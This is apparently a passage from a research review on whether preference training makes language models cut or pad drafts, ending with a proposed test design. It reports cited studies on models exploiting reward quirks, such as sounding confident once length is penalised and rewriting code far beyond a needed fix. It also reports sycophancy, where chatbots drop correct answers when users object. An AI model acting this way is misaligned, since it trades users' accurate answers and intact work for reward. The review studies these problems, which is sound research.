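A small average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers doesn't rule out a large effect after training. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. This is some evidence that length no longer matters much in preference data, and *PIKA* concludes that it wasn't the dominant factor. But the reward model chose the longest of the five answers 30.8% of the time, compared with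 the 20% expected by chance, and the 7.5% gap is about as large as the one in the Reddit summaries that led models trained with DPO to write much longer answers.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers, now has a length-controlled version that estimates how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its opponent's. In the worked example above, this correction would turn a win rate of 65% into 50%. Park and colleagues note that open models that matched strong commercial ones on the raw score fell well behind after a length correction. A model trained on the PIKA data scored about 31% with the correction and 30% without it, so padding doesn't explain its wins. Controlling for length removes a developer's incentive to pad answers, but gives no reason to make them shorter than they need to be.

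Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter and sounded more confident. It also answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice score didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

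The likely reason is that reward models also give higher scores to confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model, like the other four they tested, scored a direct wrong answer above one that began with "I'm not entirely sure". Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% across the five when the correct answer included such a hedge. The AI reviewers in the defensive-writing study, by contrast, gave higher scores to heavily qualified paragraphs. If a penalty stops a model from earning reward through length, the model can still earn some by sounding sure. Anyone who uses a length penalty to stop a chatbot from padding its revisions should therefore also check how firmly it states its claims in them.

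Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None of the papers reported enough evidence that the method had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Most evaluated the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which can't show what a chatbot will do once it is trained to maximize that reward.

### Fresh answers and revised drafts

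Nearly all of these studies test new answers rather than revisions, and a habit of answering at length may not carry over to editing. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025), 12 older models answered factual questions, and their answers were almost always much longer than the reference answers. On questions from the search engine Bing, the reference answers averaged 23 tokens, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 128 and Llama 3.1 8B's 683. In a sample of 500 answers, only about 42% of the text answered the question.

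A preference for length doesn't explain all of this. Some of the smaller models averaged well over 1,000 tokens, with a cap of about 2,000, on questions that needed only a few words, and much of what they wrote was irrelevant. They probably had trouble stopping. The older models in some families also gave shorter answers than the newer ones.

Unlike a fresh answer, a revision starts from a draft the user wrote. The length term in the worked example depends only on the output, so it favours a 260-word revision over a 140-word one by the same amount whether the draft had 100 words or 400. The term is also the same for a revision that keeps the user's sentences and one of the same length that replaces them all.

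A reward model could learn to score revisions higher for keeping the draft's content, since the draft is in the prompt, but it would need comparisons in which raters had noticed what was missing. A rater who reads two polished revisions without checking them against the draft will probably choose the one that reads better, even if it has lost a date or a caveat. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, so their results don't show how reward models score revisions.

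### Rewards designed for editing

In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) at Google built one of the earliest rewards specifically for rewriting. They used automatic rules instead of human raters to label each rewrite good or bad. A separate model checked whether the rewrite followed from the draft, to penalize invented content, and whether the draft followed from the rewrite, to penalize lost content. A rewrite was labelled bad if it failed either check or changed too little. The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs of good and bad rewrites.

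Length counted only if the user had asked for a shorter or longer text. A shortened text could have at most 60% of the original words, and an expanded one needed at least twice as many. For a request such as "make it more engaging", length didn't matter as long as the content survived, but returning a good draft almost untouched counted as a failure, which could encourage over-editing.

The strength of that pressure is unclear. The paper gives the minimum edit ratio as 1.2, meaning more word changes than words in the draft. But human rewrites in the paper's benchmark averaged 0.71 and the final model's averaged 0.29, so the 1.2 may be a misprint or use a different scale.

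| Model | Edit ratio | Rewrite follows from draft | Draft follows from rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| After, with a general reward model | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| After, with the rewriting rules added | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

A reward model trained on general preferences barely improved how much of the draft's content survived, while the version trained on the rewriting rules improved it noticeably. The final model also changed slightly more words than the others, so it wasn't just copying the draft. These checks resemble the ones used in training, so some improvement is unsurprising. Language experts who rated 80 examples scored content preservation at 1.84 out of 2, slightly above the 1.78 before reinforcement learning and below the 1.95 for rewrites by people.

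The model first learned to rewrite from examples that had their own directional biases. Edits taken from Wikipedia made passages about 10% shorter on average, while rewrites by another language model more than doubled their length. Shu and colleagues had discarded pairs that differed too little, so the examples also contained few light edits.

A reward that scores a revision without comparing it to the draft can teach a model to cut. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained a small system to edit essays by inserting, deleting or replacing words, or leaving them alone. The reward combined grammar, predictability and Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that favours short words and sentences. Deleting words is an easy way to raise such a score, so the researchers added penalties for losing meaning and changing the length. The edited essays kept 93% of their meaning by an automatic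 measure with these penalties, and 62% without them. The reward without penalties favoured deletion, but it came from formulas rather than anyone's preferences.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) made human revisions part of the reward in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. Their model suggests edits that make hostile or confused arguments more suitable for discussion, and the user can accept or reject each one. An edit counts as human-like only if it keeps the sentence's meaning about as well as human edits do, doesn't make the sentence less fluent, and has a pattern of kept, deleted, added and substituted words similar to those in a collection of more than 170,000 human edits. The reward combines the share of edits that meet these criteria with a score for the argument after those edits.

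The test of edit patterns is unusual because it rewards a typical human mix of operations instead of favouring less change. A model that deleted far more than people do could fail it even if the result read well. The test compares the model's edits with human edits in general, not with what a person would have done to this particular draft. The paper reports that the model's edits were more human-like than those of earlier systems, and that several rounds of editing made arguments almost as appropriate as a full rewrite did. An earlier system, described in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), also rewarded keeping the content, but scored the argument as a whole.

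Professional edits can also serve as preference data. When raters choose between two answers generated from scratch, the two may differ in dozens of ways, and both may be bad. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that comparing an edited text with its original is more informative, because the two differ only where an editor saw a problem. They note that Meta also used edited responses as preference data for Llama 3.1.

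Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 such pairs from LAMP, always marking the professional's version as the preferred one. Their best reward model matched human judgements of writing quality 74% of the time, while the general-purpose language models they tested did little better than chance. Experienced writers who compared texts ranked by the reward model agreed with its rankings 66% of the time.

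These reward models learn which paragraph is better without measuring whether it is faithful to a draft, so an entirely different paragraph could score just as well. The models may also favor deletion, because the LAMP editors deleted more often than they inserted. That might suit padded fiction from a chatbot but not a terse email from a person.

Even for grammar correction, AI judges often disagree about which revision is better. The dataset in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) began with 8,093 pairs of corrections, and all three AI judges agreed on only 59.9% of them. The final 2,400 pairs all come from these unanimous cases, which makes them cleaner training data but leaves out the cases where the choice between a light correction and a thorough one was hardest.

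Research on code has gone further in penalizing unnecessary changes, partly because tests can show whether a repair works. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes a model rewarded only for producing correct code. During training, its repairs became more accurate, but it also rewrote more and more of each program, because a large rewrite could also produce correct code. A model rewarded for a good final paragraph could likewise learn to rewrite more of the text.

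In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), researchers planted known bugs in 400 programs and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 changed more code than necessary. Telling the models to preserve the existing code reduced the average excess, measured by edit distance, from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning also taught models to make smaller edits, and this generalized to unfamiliar bugs better than training on examples did.

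*CROCODIL* (2026) penalizes a model's edit according to its size relative to the developer's own edit to the same program. Size is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). An edit the same size as the developer's scores 1/(1 + α), where α sets how steep the penalty is, and larger edits score lower. This could work for prose if a person had revised each draft, but without tests to check that the revision did what was asked, a model could score well by changing almost nothing.

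## Whether preference training causes the lean

Preference training probably explains part of the polished style in models' revisions. Whether it also makes models shorten or lengthen drafts is unknown, because most experiments that compare stages of training use other tasks, such as continuing a story. These experiments can show when a writing habit appears, but not whether it carries over to revision.

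### A reward for length and a shorter draft

The simplest theory, that models lengthen drafts because early preference training rewarded longer answers, wrongly predicts how models trained that way revise long texts. Llama 3.1 Nemotron cut long student essays by a quarter or more in the CLEAR experiment, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra slightly shortened news articles.

A reward for length could coexist with shortening if models have a preferred length. Training might raise the preferred length without changing how strongly the model moves each draft toward it. In the earlier invented example, the preferred length was 300 words and each revision closed 20% of the gap on the log scale. The table shows what happens if training raises it to 400 words.

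| Words in the draft | Words after revision, preferred length 300 | Words after revision, preferred length 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 132 |
| 300 | 300 | 318 |
| 900 | 722 | 765 |

Training makes every revision about 6% longer, but the 900-word draft still shrinks when revised. Someone who tested only the trained model on long drafts might conclude that training had favoured brevity, when it had favoured length. The reward for length doesn't explain the shortening in this example, so the pull toward a preferred length must come from something else.

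Several newer reward models penalize long answers, which could make revisions shorter. To predict the direction of a model's revisions, we would therefore need to know what the reward favoured as well as whether the model went through preference training.

Preference training could also shape revisions without rewarding length. It might teach a model to apply one favoured style to every draft. If raters score single replies, it might teach the model to guess what a user wants instead of asking. It might also teach the model to treat any criticism as a reason to change the text.

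### One favoured style

A base model has gone through pretraining but no later training, so comparing it with the finished chatbot shows what the later stages added. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for Llama 3, using thousands of English texts, from academic articles to TV scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next.

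The finished Llama models and GPT-4o used participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. The larger finished Llama model used "unease" 63 times as often as people and "palpable" 47 times as often. The smaller base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because one output repeated it 308 times.

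Pretraining alone therefore doesn't seem to produce this dense, noun-heavy style, at least when a model continues someone else's text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) supports this, since a Llama 3.1 base model matched human variation in style better than any other model tested. But Meta's later training of Llama combined example replies with preference data. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that either raters' preferences or tuning tasks such as summarization could explain the differences between models, but they couldn't tell which. The comparison in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) is further confounded because its base models are an older generation than its instruction-tuned ones.

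Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base and finished versions of several models on essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the finished models'. Some of the gap arose because only the finished models received their prompts in a chat format. When three finished models received the same plain prompt as their base versions, their detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

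Testing whether preference training contributes requires a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each stage of training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four checkpoints of OLMo 32B, an open model: the base model, and the model after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They cut off human stories at four points and had each checkpoint continue them. The table gives the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

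| | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human authors' style | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories (human authors = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Reduction in the unevenness of topic changes, compared with human authors | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Instruction tuning increased the distance from human style by 0.16, and DPO added another 0.12. The first increase is hard to interpret because the base model received only the story, while the other models also received an instruction to continue it. DPO's contribution is clearer because the checkpoints before and after it received the same instruction.

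The variation between stories also points to DPO. The base model's style was erratic. Instruction tuning reduced the variation to slightly below the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half the human level. Variation among five continuations of the same story also fell, to 0.83 times the base model's level after instruction tuning and about 0.4 times that level after DPO.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found a similar narrowing when they had models simulate groups of people. The simulated individuals generally differed less from one another in models trained with human or AI feedback than in versions with only instruction tuning.

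The style of the OLMo continuations also depended less and less on the source. Fiction from *The New Yorker* differed from amateur stories by as much as 0.61 on the same scale, but the final model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01. A model that treated drafts the same way would change them more the further they were from the favoured style. Van Nuenen found roughly this pattern in revisions, where transcribed speech changed most, Reddit posts less and written recollections least.

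The OLMo continuations became calmer, too. A classifier labelled 47% of the sentences in the base model's continuations as expressing conflict, compared with 7.5% for the final model and about 20% for the human *New Yorker* continuations. This resembles the way small models calmed hostile messages when asked to polish them, though story narration and angry comments are different kinds of text.

### Evidence against a general effect of preference training

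Not every writing habit comes from the usual sequence of instruction tuning and DPO. *Not X, but When* (2026) tracks an overused Mandarin construction across 12 open checkpoints with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Five were base models, five were instruction-tuned, and two had also gone through DPO. Ten of the 12 used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and none used it more than 1.41 times. The human rate was 0.94, while commercial models ranged from 2.38 to 8.68. DPO on the open datasets wasn't enough to produce the habit, but it could still come from preferences those datasets lack, since commercial models are probably much larger and go through more kinds of training.

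Anand and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning matters more than the later stages. They identified a direction in a model's internal activations that separates the finished model from its base version, then removed it while the model was writing. In models built on Llama 3.1 8B, removing it after instruction tuning reduced detection by 51 percentage points for college essays and 56 points for fiction. Removing it after DPO did not reduce detection for either.

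Pangram still flagged 99% of the texts by the final model in that family, so these zeros don't mean the recognizable style had gone away. Later training may have spread the style across more of the model, so that removing a single direction no longer has much effect. The test can't measure how much of the style each training stage introduced.

The order of training also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models along five paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and after it, because a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages. The OLMo results therefore show only what DPO added to one instruction-tuned model. The same DPO data might have had a larger effect, or none, on a model tuned on different instruction examples.

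Even the strongest evidence for a preference effect doesn't show what the raters rewarded. Li and colleagues mention earlier researchers' argument that annotators prefer familiar text. That might explain why the rewritten stories in van Nuenen were more predictable to GPT-2, an early language model, than the originals. But pretraining could have the same effect, because it teaches a model which phrases are common.

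### Guessing instead of asking

A model told to "make this better" could ask whether the user wants a shorter or fuller text. Raters who see only the first reply have little reason to reward that question, because a revised draft looks more useful.

Suppose that 60% of the users who send a vague request with a certain kind of draft want it shorter, and 40% want it longer. A rater gives a revision 1 point if it goes the way the user wanted and 0 if it doesn't. A clarifying question also gets 0, since it contains no revision. Cutting then scores 0.6 points on average and expanding scores 0.4. The best policy is to cut every time, so the model learns to always cut when only 60% of users want that. This happens even though the raters in this example have no preference for short texts.

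Scoring the whole conversation could change the result. Suppose answering a question takes the user q units of time and effort, and dealing with an unwanted draft takes w. Asking then always takes q, while cutting first takes 0.4w on average, so asking is better only if w is more than 2.5 times q. For a short email, the user can glance at the new version and type "no, longer", so guessing may be better. An unwanted revision of a twenty-page report causes far more trouble, especially if the user doesn't notice that a caveat is missing. Rarely asking questions may therefore be sensible in many chats.

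Some research suggests that training on preference data makes models less likely to ask questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) studied the things people say to check that they understand each other, such as clarifying questions. Models did this less than people, and training on preference data reduced it further.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried to reverse the tendency to guess. They scored each reply by simulating later turns of the conversation, so a question could earn credit for the better answer it led to. Their tests used factual questions with several possible interpretations. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a similar method and includes work on documents. A simulated user responds over several turns, and the reward depends on the whole exchange.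 Both methods are forms of preference training, so the tendency to guess seems to come from judging replies one at a time rather than from preference training itself.

A model that replies to vague feedback with "shorter or longer?" should have a weaker directional bias than one that revises without clarification. We know of no study that has trained a model to reply this way and then measured the direction of its edits under vague feedback. It would also be useful to know whether most of the raters' guesses about drafts lean the same way, because otherwise this mechanism can't produce a bias.

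### Treating criticism as a demand for change

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had chatbots answer factual questions, then told them the answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. The chatbots often abandoned correct answers. This challenge resembles vague feedback because it implies a fault without identifying one.

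In the same study, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which of two replies people chose. But when one model was followed through reinforcement learning, only some kinds of sycophancy increased. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must also have contributed.

Sycophancy is harder to identify in revision than in factual answers. A model should keep a correct date when a user doubts it, but a user's complaint that a paragraph "isn't quite working" is a reason to change the paragraph, even if other readers would like it. A change is clearly needless only if the user would have preferred the original after seeing both. Sycophancy also predicts more editing but not its direction, which would have to come from something else, such as a favoured style.

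Needless changes are easier to count in code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, models were asked to fix a function with a known bug. For one bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required. Among 530 working repairs with very large edits, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% reworked how the function processed its data. Bugs in code that selects part of a list led to the largest unnecessary changes, although models repaired these bugs more often than most other kinds. So the models were rewriting code they could fix with a small change.

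The researchers suggest that models treat the existing code as suspect and try to produce something robust. This seems similar to how GPT models added caveats when asked to make a paragraph survive peer review. In both cases, being told to expect faults seems to make a model defend the text against problems nobody has raised. However, the code did contain a bug, so the experiment shows overcorrection rather than deference to a mistaken user.

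The study also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs. For two of the methods, the model generated eight repairs of each program. One method taught it to imitate the smallest working repairs, and the other used DPO to teach it to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest. The table shows how much the trained models changed the programs beyond what was necessary, where 0 means no excess.

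| Training | Kinds of bug used in training | New kinds of bug |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest working repairs | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| DPO, smallest repair preferred to largest | 0.021 | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct code | Not reported | 0.189 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct code and penalizing large edits | 0.046 | 0.050 |

Preference training can teach restraint, though in this case the restraint carried over only partly to new kinds of bug. With reinforcement learning, the penalty for large edits reduced the excess by almost three-quarters. The behaviour the reward favours seems to matter more than whether a model learns from preferences. That would also fit the defensive-writing results. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models on feedback, but GPT-6-astra retracted far more of the authors' claims after criticism than Claude Opus 5.5 did,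 so the two companies' training evidently favours different responses to criticism.

### Causes other than preference training

Instruction tuning may teach models how to revise before preference training begins. If the examples include many summaries, a model could learn to compress whatever text it receives. Other examples could teach it to expand. Google trained its rewriting model, RewriteLM, on examples that included cuts and large expansions but few light edits.

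The form of the output also matters. A chatbot normally writes out the whole text again, including the sentences it keeps. *Reviser* (2026) compares this approach with a model that writes only the changes. The two models had the same size, training data and number of training steps, but they were trained from different starting models. The model that wrote only changes scored higher on a standard set of editing tasks and matched the reference revision exactly about twice as often.

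The model that wrote only changes gained most of its advantage on requests to make biased sentences neutral, where the full rewriter changed words it should have kept. The smaller version of the full rewriter scored 49.0 on these requests, compared with 66.5 for the model that wrote only changes and 69.1 for copying the input. However, the model that wrote only changes also left most texts nearly unchanged when it was supposed to paraphrase them. Still, the scores are good evidence that some over-editing comes from how a model produces a revision, regardless of what raters prefer.

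Pretraining could also contribute, because published prose has usually been edited. Base models write in a style close to that of humans, which counts against a simple version of this idea. But continuing a text doesn't require a model to improve it, and a model asked to revise might draw on what it learned from edited prose and writing advice. This is difficult to test because base models follow instructions poorly.

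Developers may also penalize length directly when they train models to solve math or programming problems. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each sentence had two correct forms, and one was usually shorter, for example because it omitted an optional "that". With a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model almost always chose the shorter form by the end of every run. Without a length penalty, how often it chose the shorter form varied between runs, from never to always.

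The model also began to omit "that" in constructions it wasn't trained on. The effect spread to only one of four unrelated grammatical constructions, and only when there was no KL penalty. Clark and colleagues think this kind of pressure is more likely to come from training on problems with checkable answers than from human feedback, which has tended to reward length.

This mechanism could produce small cuts like those GPT-5.6 Terra made to news articles, which lost about 15 words each. That is fewer than one word per sentence if the sentences averaged 20 words. GPT-5.6 Terra was among the models Clark and colleagues tested, and nearly all the recent ones favoured compressed constructions. But we don't know whether OpenAI used a length penalty. Omitting one optional word from every 20-word sentence would shorten a text by only 5%, so the mechanism can't explain cuts of 25% or more unless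 it also leads models to drop phrases and ideas.

In the OLMo family, this compressed style grew stronger from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, and again in the version trained to reason at length. But Li and colleagues found that the final reinforcement learning stage barely changed OLMo's fiction. They followed the instruction-tuned version rather than the reasoning one, and measured different features. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

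Product settings are easier to rule out, at least for the change of style. Chat apps add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, but van Nuenen called the models through their APIs and still found large shifts. Moving the revision request from the user's message to the system prompt left the pattern of changes largely the same, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 100 stories. Replies could run to 4,096 tokens, far more than stories averaging 244 words needed. A lower limit could still shorten revisions of long documents.

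Temperature, which controls how random the output is, also made little difference to the revised stories. The patterns at different temperatures had correlations above 0.96. Temperature can matter more for base models. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, GPT-3.5's completion mode matched human variation very well at a temperature of 1 but was among the worst at 0. A comparison between a base model and a chatbot could therefore confuse the effect of training with the effect of temperature.

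### How strong each link is

van Nuenen says explicitly that comparing finished models can't separate the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and system defaults. The same is true of the essay revisions studied by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which models from three companies moved texts in a similar direction. Agreement between companies suggests a shared cause, but they share much of their pretraining material as well as their training methods.

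In the table, "shown" means an experiment tested the link directly, and "suggested" means the evidence is indirect, mixed or limited to a few models.

| Link | Grade | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining gives models a more uniform, recognizable style | Shown | The tests mostly used continuations |
| Preference training adds to this beyond instruction tuning | Suggested | The clearest stage-by-stage results come from one model |
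| The same training causes the style shift in revisions | Suggested | The shifts look similar, but nobody has traced them through the stages |
| Preference data discourage clarifying questions | Suggested | The evidence comes from conversations and factual questions |
| Guessing instead of asking gives revisions a direction | Untested | It requires a majority preference that nobody has measured |
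| Preference training makes models give in to criticism | Suggested | Some sycophancy exists before reinforcement learning |
| Giving in leads to needless edits of sound prose | Untested | The nearest evidence concerns code with real bugs |
| A length penalty makes models prefer shorter wording | Shown | The experiment used one small model and no drafts |
| Preference training changes the length of revisions under vague feedback | Untested | It requires the same drafts and request at each stage |

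We know of no study that gives the same drafts and the same vague request to checkpoints from before and after preference training. The closest is the RewriteLM experiment, which tested a rewriting model before and after reinforcement learning. An ordinary preference reward had little effect on how heavily the model edited or how much of the draft's content it kept. But the model dates from 2023 and had already learned to rewrite from thousands of examples. Many of its instructions also specified the change the user wanted, which left much less open than a request only to "make this better".

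## How to measure a directional lean

Anyone who can send about 600 requests to a language model can test whether its revisions have a directional bias. In the basic test, the tester prepares three versions of each of 196 short texts and sends every version to the model with the same vague comment. Choosing the texts is the hardest part, because if they are padded, a model that cuts 10% of each one is editing well rather than showing a bias.

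### Drafts that need a cut, an addition or no change

The test starts from a finished text, such as the 200-word library paragraph after a good editor has revised it. To make a padded draft, the editor adds 40 words that repeat points already in the paragraph. To make a draft with a gap, the editor removes 33 words of information that a funder needs, such as the cost of opening on Sundays.

| Draft | Words | Right edit | Logarithm of the ideal length ratio |
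|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 240 | Cut the repetition | −0.18 |
| Finished | 200 | None | 0 |
| With a gap | 167 | Restore the missing facts | +0.18 |

Padding lengthens one draft by the same factor that the gap shortens the other, so a model that repairs both perfectly has an average log change in length of zero. If the test used only padded drafts, a good editor would look biased toward cutting.

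The model must also be able to fill the gap. A model given only the paragraph doesn't have the cost of Sunday opening, so it has to invent a figure or leave the gap alone. Every request should therefore include the same page of notes, with the missing facts and some that the paragraph doesn't need. The model gets these notes with the finished text too, so if the notes encourage additions, the effect will be visible there.

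*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closest to this design, though it uses lists instead of prose. Its 240 items are lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. Each list appears once in correct form, once with two plausible wrong answers added, and once with two right answers missing. A model then outputs which answers to remove and which to add.

| Model | Planted extras removed | Planted omissions restored | Removals per correct list | Additions per correct list |
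|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

On the correct lists, the two smaller models removed more answers than they added, while the largest added five times as many as it removed. The design can therefore detect a bias in either direction. The models are old and a vocabulary list is much simpler than a paragraph, so the numbers may not apply to prose.

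A model may also shorten drafts on average because it detects padding more easily than gaps, even if it has no preference for short text. Suppose it cuts the padded library paragraph from 240 words to 200 but lengthens the one with a gap only from 167 to 170. The two log length ratios average −0.08, although every cut was correct. To test for this, the researcher can repeat the request with a comment that names the gap. If the model then adds the missing cost, it had left the cost out because it failed to detect the gap.

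Creating a draft that lacks a particular fact is harder than deleting a sentence. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove single facts from clinical notes and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of their 126 attempts at complete removal passed a check. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A second person who hasn't seen the finished text should therefore confirm that each draft lacks something a reader would want.

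### Texts that should stay as they are

To test whether a model can leave good text alone, give it a finished revision and count how often it returns the text unchanged. *Reviser* runs this test with reference revisions on two models, one that writes only the changes and one that rewrites the full text. The full rewriter did better on this test, although the other model scored higher on a standard set of editing tasks.

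People can find it hard to agree on whether a text is finished. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had models give feedback on short stories and asked three people to judge each piece of feedback. When a model had called a story "perfect as-is", the judges often disagreed about whether it was, with an agreement score of only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A safer choice of finished text is one that several editors, working separately, have each returned almost unchanged.

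The prompt shouldn't contain examples of finished texts. The models in that study called about 12% of stories perfect when they had no examples, and 24% when the prompt showed two examples, one of them a perfect story.

A researcher should also send the finished text with a neutral request, such as "Revise this if it needs it." The comment "This isn't quite working" implies a fault, so a model may edit a finished text only because of the comment. The difference between the two results shows how much the implied criticism contributes to the edits. In both cases, the size and direction of the changes matter more than whether the text came back identical, since a test for identical text would count one moved comma as a failure.

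### The same text at several lengths

If a model has a preferred length, testing it on texts of only one length can give the wrong answer. Comparing short emails with long reports wouldn't solve this, because they differ in genre as well as length.

A researcher can take a 900-word text made of short sections that each make sense alone and use it to make three drafts: the first section (100 words), the first three or so sections (300 words), and the whole text. All three have the same author and about the same density. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the researcher chose where to cut each text.

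For the finished texts, the researcher then fits the line

ln(L′/L) = a − b ln(L/300)

where a is the bias at 300 words, and L, L′ and b mean the same as in the preferred-length formula. A model that cuts the same share of every text has a negative a and a b near zero. If a is −0.05 and b is 0.2, the line crosses zero at 300 × e^(a/b), or about 234 words, so the model lengthens texts shorter than that and shortens longer ones.

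### Comments from vague to specific

The comments should become more specific in steps, each adding one of the things that vague feedback leaves out.

| What the comment specifies | Padded draft | Draft with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | This paragraph isn't quite working for me yet. | This paragraph isn't quite working for me yet. |
| Fault | This paragraph makes the same point more than once. | This paragraph leaves out something that funders need. |
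| Fault and place | The second half makes the same point twice over. | The last two sentences leave out the cost. |
| Fault, place and direction | Please cut the repeated point from the second half. | Please add the cost to the last two sentences. |
| Fault, place, direction and size | Cut about forty repeated words from the second half. | Add about thirty words on cost at the end. |

Every comment is eight or nine words long, so comment length can't explain a difference between the rows. The specific comments ask for cuts as often as additions.

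*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why that balance matters. It tested how five research agents, which search the web and write long reports, revised their work. The vaguest request was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." Others asked for a particular addition or correction, or for a change of format. Each report had a list of points it should cover. The break rate is the share of points covered in the earlier draft that the revision covered less well or not at all.

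The break rate, averaged across the five agents, was 13% after the vague request, 21% after a request about format and 32% after a request about content. So vague feedback did the least damage to what was already there. But the content requests mostly asked for missing material, so the benchmark can't show whether their higher break rate came from being specific or from asking agents to add material. A low break rate may also mean an agent changed very little.

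The last row of the comment table checks whether the model can follow directions at all. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten versions of open models the same drafts and asked them to add or cut exactly 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut more words than requested and added fewer. A model like that could shorten drafts under a vague comment even if it attempted to add words as often as to cut them. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

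A model may treat a comment typed straight after a pasted draft as part of the draft, so a test of vague feedback should mark the end of the draft clearly and in the same way every time. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) tests each of 300 editing examples under six matched conditions, some of which differ only in how the prompt separates the pasted text from the comment.

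### Who wrote the draft

One sentence in the prompt can attribute the draft to the model, the user or a colleague. This attribution could matter a great deal, since in Santagata and De Nobili's study GPT-3.5 shortened far more of the summaries when the prompt labelled them as its own.

The text has to be the same under all three labels, because the real author can also affect the result. Jiang and colleagues gave models up to eight attempts to reach an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded with 76% of its own drafts and 81% to 85% of drafts by three other models. Truthful labels would have made this difference look like an effect of the label.

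The draft should also appear in the user's message every time, even when it is labelled as the model's own. Putting it in an earlier model reply would change its position as well as its label.

### The human comparison

Researchers can use planted faults to check whether a model's edits are right, and can compare the edits with human revisions to check whether they are unusual. At least two professional editors who don't know the author should revise each draft, using the same notes and comment as the model. For each draft, researchers subtract the editors' average log length ratio from the model's, then average these differences across drafts. Having at least two editors also lets researchers measure how much people's revisions differ.

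Both the editors and the model should do part of the test with an extra sentence saying that they may add to the text, cut from it or leave it alone. In the Lego experiment by Adams and colleagues, a similar reminder made people more likely to remove a block. If the reminder changes the model's average, the model had probably been overlooking one of the options.

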